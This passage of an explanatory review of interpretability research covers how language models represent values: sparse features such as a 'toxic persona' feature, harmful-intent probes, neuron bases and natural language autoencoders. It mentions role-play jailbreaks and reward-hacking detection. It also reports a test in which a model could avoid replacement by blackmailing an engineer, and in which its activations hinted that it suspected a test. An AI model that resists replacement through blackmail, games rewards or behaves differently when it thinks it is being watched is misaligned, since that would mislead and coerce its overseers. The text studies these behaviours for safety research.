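The researchers describe one of the ten features as a type of character, six as tones such as sarcasm and understatement, and three as related to fiction or first-person narration. None of the ten represents a value such as cruelty or honesty.

The "toxic persona" feature seems to represent a character. It activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training) that tell the model to play a role, and steering with it makes the model talk like a comic villain. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of their features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

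Villains in stories tend to be cruel, greedy and contemptuous of the law all at once, so a single feature for villainy helps a model predict what they say next. Behaviour that involves many values could therefore depend on one feature, even if the model represents each of those values in many pieces. This would be a mixed result for anyone looking for a dictionary of values, because the feature that controls the behaviour doesn't separate cruelty from greed.

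Style also explains some of the effect. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers than those fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active. The grading scheme put satirical and absurd answers in a separate category, so such answers can't account for the whole misalignment score.

One could test whether a feature tracks a character type or a value by writing two scenes, one where a villain politely orders coffee and one where a usually gentle nurse torments a patient. A villain feature should respond to the first scene and a cruelty feature to the second.

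### Harmful intent on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The best-known negative result comes from a 2025 study in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse features with plain probes for detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts. To make the task difficult, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others innocent by adding an instruction, such as to count the words in the request. A further 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making requests innocent.

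They expected sparse features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A plain probe can use any quirk of its training data, whereas a probe restricted to a few features might pick out danger and violence and ignore the rest. The opposite happened:

| Probe, in a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe on the activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
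| Plain probe on the dictionary's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Probe on about 20 features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the plain probe |
| Probe on one feature | poor, even on the training prompts | usually well below the plain probe |

The probe on the reconstruction (second row) can draw on every feature, so it should match the plain probe if harmful intent is merely distributed over many of them. It does worse, so the dictionary must have lost some of the relevant information. Any further loss with 20 features could come from the concept being distributed, or from features that track incidental properties of the training prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the sparse probes and the plain one.

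Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, or it may be such a combination but the dictionary learned it badly. They also consider that the concept might just be vague, but then it is surprising that the plain probe did so well.

That success weighs against the view that value concepts follow no fixed pattern. Whether a prompt about explosives is harmful depends on what the user wants done with the text, since the same words can be a request for help or a counting exercise. Yet the model computes something close to the answer and stores it along one direction. The dictionary's failure therefore isn't evidence that harmful intent depends too much on context for a model to represent simply.

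Some researchers dispute that this was a fair test. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested a general claim about classifiers, that they work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than a claim about dictionaries in particular. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the dictionary failed to find the right concepts.

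Another commenter pointed out that the labels express a human concept and the model may use a slightly different one. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops fight with "schmonor", which resembles honour but isn't the same. The general needs to understand schmonor to predict the troops, but needs to recognise honour to get them to fight honourably. A probe trained on human labels helps to recognise the human concept. A dictionary might help to understand the model's own concept, but accuracy on human labels can't show whether it does.

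### Benchmarks of probing and steering

Tests on other concepts support the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) combined sparse features with standard classifiers and found no consistent improvement over the standard classifiers alone. According to Smith and colleagues, sparse probes rarely outperformed the standard classifiers in that study, and did so mainly when many training labels were wrong. Sparse probes did better where one feature closely matched the concept and worse on subtler concepts, which is discouraging for detecting fairness or loyalty. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but that this may be a poor guide to their usefulness.

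Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' negative results on steering and on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The steering experiments on values are less one-sided. Sparse features steered about as well as averaged directions for both the moral foundations and the value circle, but equal performance is not a strong reason to build a dictionary just for steering.

Successful steering is also weak evidence about what a direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Two other directions each steered towards one task, but adding them together could steer the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt deliberately trained the directions to have these effects, so ordinary features may be more consistent. But a feature that makes a model fairer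 at one strength could do something else at another, so researchers should report its effects at several strengths.

Newer work hasn't reversed the conclusion about recognition. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to get a high score. Researchers had examples of this value-laden behaviour to label, and plain probes suit such cases.

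### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores show that a dictionary has learned anything real. They first built artificial 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only 3 of them. A TopK dictionary recovered nearly all the directions.

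When some directions were much more common than others, as is true of real concepts, the TopK dictionary recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. Cruelty is much rarer in text than commas or past tenses, so a dictionary could miss it while still reconstructing activations well.

The researchers then turned to real models and trained dictionaries with some parts held at or near random values. In one version the features' directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move only slightly from a random starting point, and in a third the encoder's weights were random. The paper's summary figures show how little this changed the scores:

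| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random dictionary in the second version can still learn a lot. Its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points, which leaves 36% of their squared length free. Such a feature can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept, and its encoder is fully trained. The result therefore shows that these scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but not that trained dictionaries are no better than noise. Someone who finds an interpretable "cruelty" feature should check whether a partly random dictionary contains one that looks equally good.

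The toxic persona feature is supported by more than a high interpretability score, because steering with it changes behaviour in both directions. The researchers are unlikely to have found it among 2.1 million candidates by luck alone. If misalignment depended on one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best of 2.1 million random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with it, so steering along that random direction would mostly change the model's activations in unrelated ways. However, a dictionary of the second, partly random kind might contain a similar feature.

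### Neurons as the units

Researchers took up dictionaries because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In autumn 2026, several of them argued that this had been a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reexamined the image model that had supplied the classic examples of superposition. After changes to its architecture, but not to its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than mixtures of unrelated things. As the network grew, these concepts split into narrower ones, such as kinds of car.

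Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Much of what looks like a mix of unrelated jobs is one job that has expanded to related inputs. For example, one neuron started by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity is counted and on what counts as one job. A neuron for cruelty that also responded to true-crime podcasts would probably be counted as having one main job.

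The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, and a passage about cruelty is much easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about surgery.

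*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published soon afterwards, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, the list of active ones can be far too long for a person to read.

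Neurons have one advantage for values that depend on context. In many current language models, each neuron takes two readings of the activation x and multiplies them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The neuron then multiplies a fixed direction by a and adds the result to the model's activation. Suppose the first reading measures pleasure and the second is positive for kind acts and negative for cruel ones. The neuron is then inactive without pleasure, positive for pleasure in kindness and negative for pleasure in cruelty. So one neuron can compute the interaction that the additive model of the four ratings could not fit, though whether models contain such a neuron is unknown.

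Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, also tested neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is easier to describe than its causes. They also found that changing what a model says about a fact usually takes many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts.

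In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons therefore have much the same weakness at detection as dictionaries, but they require no extra training.

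If values are distributed across neurons the way facts are, selecting neurons by their descriptions risks missing relevant ones. A search for "cruelty" would find neurons whose descriptions mention it but miss those for mockery, helplessness or consent, which the model may need to judge a particular case.

### Descriptions in sentences

The other alternative doesn't use a list of units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to translate activations into words and back. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of texts. Training then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions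 that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Sentences can express relations that a list of active features leaves out. The features "act", "death" and "rescue" don't distinguish turning the runaway train from pushing the man, but "he kills the man in order to stop the train" does. Sentences can also describe a surgeon causing pain to help a patient who agreed to it. Nobody has to decide in advance which combinations of considerations should get their own feature.

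The descriptions also provide evidence about why a model behaves well. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer, and it declined. Its written reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model declined because it suspected a test, its choice reveals less about its disposition than if it declined out of concern for the engineer. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers varied how realistic the scenarios were. More realistic scenarios produced fewer descriptions of the model suspecting a test.

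The verbaliser produces false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

That is a serious problem for context-bound values, because the moral judgement depends on the details. A description that gets the theme right (a hospital, a patient in pain) but invents the patient's consent gets the morality wrong. The training reward may do little to correct this. In the phrases Liga and colleagues tested, the difference between the better and worse versions made up only a small part of the activation, and the autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. These results come from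 different models and measures, but they suggest that a description could omit the moral difference and still earn a good reward.

Researchers can test a description of a model's activations by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme. They rebuilt activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave even ones because its instructions rewarded them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. The same method would work for a moral case, by changing "to save the patient" to "for amusement" and checking whether the model's verdict on the surgeon changes.

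### Finding a value nobody has named

Dictionaries have a better record at discovery than at recognition. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using only their fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, where a person reading the descriptions could have noticed them. But identifying which features cause misbehaviour still required a test for that misbehaviour.

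Smith and colleagues found that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Dictionaries aren't the only way to find such flaws in a dataset, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results with simpler methods.

Natural language autoencoders can also suggest explanations that nobody was looking for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers untranslated.

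Marks thinks that most of the benefit of interpretability comes from cases where people know what they are looking for but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might answer truthfully, or it might say what its user believes. If users are right in every labelled example, the two policies give the same answers and a probe can't learn to tell them apart. A dictionary might have separate features for them, and a researcher could then remove the one for repeating the user's beliefs. One commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better examples.

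None of the discoveries so far is a new value. Villains, sarcasm and Russian speakers are all familiar concepts that turned up in unexpected places. A value without a name would be harder to notice, because people and language models label features with words they already have. An unfamiliar moral concern might be labelled "miscellaneous complaints". A verbaliser has more room to describe it because it writes sentences, but it is likely to use familiar phrases too.

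Researchers could test this by planting such a value in a model. They could fine-tune the model on stories whose characters consistently condemn something English has no word for, such as making a person's private habit into a public example, then give investigators the model but not the stories. The investigators would have to describe the value well enough to predict which new acts the model condemns. Anthropic has run a similar exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, and automated investigators equipped with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of the misalignment more often than those with other tools.
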